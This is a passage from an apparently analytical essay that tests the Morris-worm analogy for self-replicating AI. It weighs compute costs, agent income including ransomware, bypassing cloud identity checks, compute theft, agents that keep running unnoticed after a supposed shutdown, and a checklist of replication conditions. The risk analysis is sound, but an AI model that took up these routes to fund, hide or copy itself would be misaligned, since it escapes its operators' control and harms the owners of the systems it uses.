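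Air and colleagues give rental prices of $1 to $2 an hour for the single A100 GPU that ran their smaller models, and $5 to $8 for the two H100s that ran Qwen3.5-122B. Running one copy all month would therefore cost about $730 to $1,460 on the A100 and $3,650 to $5,840 on the two H100s. At the H100 price per chip, the eight chips for GLM-5.2 would cost about $15,000 to $23,000 a month.

An agent that paid its own way would have to earn at least that much. Qu and colleagues write the condition as:

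E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, using other tools and services, renting servers, paying transaction fees and redoing failed work. An agent that only breaks even can survive but has no money left to pay for another copy.

Evidence that agents can earn this much is weak. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Renting an A100 for a week costs between $168 and $336, so the income might just have covered the rent for one small copy. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. That result is out of date as a measure of ability, since the length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months,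 according to a METR estimate that Air and colleagues cite. But a better success rate does not guarantee a profit, and Qu and colleagues found no thorough benchmark that measured both income and costs.

Rohlf, although a sceptic, thought that an AI agent might find money fairly easily. Payments too small for a person to live on could add up for a machine that works all day, and one reward for reporting a software flaw might pay for months of computing. Crime could bring in much more. Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to run 70 copies of Qwen3.5-122B for a year at the higher rental price. Police attention might expose such an agent, but Rohlf doubted that the threat of arrest would deter it, because a large vector of numbers cannot be punished.

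Money alone may not be enough to rent a server, because many cloud companies check their customers' identities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, says that models could not reliably pass these checks and could not yet operate on their own for long periods. Qu and colleagues point to services that accept cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold without a bank account. In July, OpenAI's agents got around these checks by taking over somebody else's test environment. They kept their attack going for days, but hundreds of them worked together, and OpenAI was paying for the models.

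Stealing computing power would avoid paying for it. Guan and colleagues say that an attacker using their worm would pay nothing extra for each new infection, since the worm runs its model on captured machines. Morris's worm also spread at no extra cost, but GPU time is valuable enough for owners to watch how it is used. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a less obvious form of theft, in which a company believes it has shut down its agents but they keep running on its own resources as a "shadow population". The company might go on paying for them.

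The need for upkeep makes a lasting AI population less likely than the comparison with the worm suggests, and it gives cloud companies and payment services a chance to intervene. This obstacle has also weakened less than the other main one Rohlf identified, the difficulty of breaking in. But if a population of agents found a reliable income, it could use the money to replace copies that defenders removed, which the worm could do only by breaking into more machines.

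### Why the analogy misleads in both directions

An analogy supports a prediction only if the causes of the original result are also present in the new case. The worm crossed the country in an evening because it was tiny and many of its targets ran the same software. People noticed it quickly because its limit on copies failed, and removed it in two days because its routes of entry were fixed.

The worm spread overnight because of conditions that would not hold for an escaped GLM-5.2, so its speed is no reason to expect the model to fill the internet by morning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also exaggerates when it says that monitoring requests to a model and shutting down servers would become ineffective once an AI could reliably replicate. That might be true of AIs that run their own copies of the weights on machines with many different owners, but it is false of agents that call a company's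 model.

The comparison can also lead people to underestimate an AI outbreak, which might be hard to notice, do deliberate damage and continue after administrators have installed a few patches. The worm was discovered largely because of Morris's mistakes, which the next program's author, or the program itself, might not repeat. Company policies may also have become too relaxed about self-copying. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but removed it from the list in the 2026 version of its policy. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release. These changes could be reasonable if other tests catch dangerous models first, but they came while models were getting much better at copying themselves.

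One remedy is to replace the word "worm" with a list of conditions. Formal Philosophy's *Pure AI, applied AI, and AI mind viruses* (2026) says that an AI system can directly replicate only if it can do all of the following:

- read enough of itself, or obtain an equivalent copy
- write to lasting storage
- get access to computing power
- start the software that runs it
- connect the new copy's inputs and outputs
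- obtain or bypass the necessary permissions

By this test, Palisade's Qwen agents could replicate in the laboratory. According to published accounts of the July attack, OpenAI's agents did not meet the first condition because they never obtained their own weights. They still did harm, so a system can be dangerous without meeting every condition.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four events that people often confuse: breaking into a system, breaking out of containment, escaping completely, and infiltrating an organisation from within. He says the first two have happened and the others remain hypothetical, and warns that confusing them leads people to overreact in some ways and underreact in others.

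The comparison with the worm draws attention to escape, because the worm spread across machines that belonged to other people. METR's report on rogue deployments is about agents already working inside AI companies. An agent there would have much less need to move hundreds of gigabytes across the internet, pass a cloud provider's identity check or earn money, because the company already has the weights and hardware and pays for the electricity.
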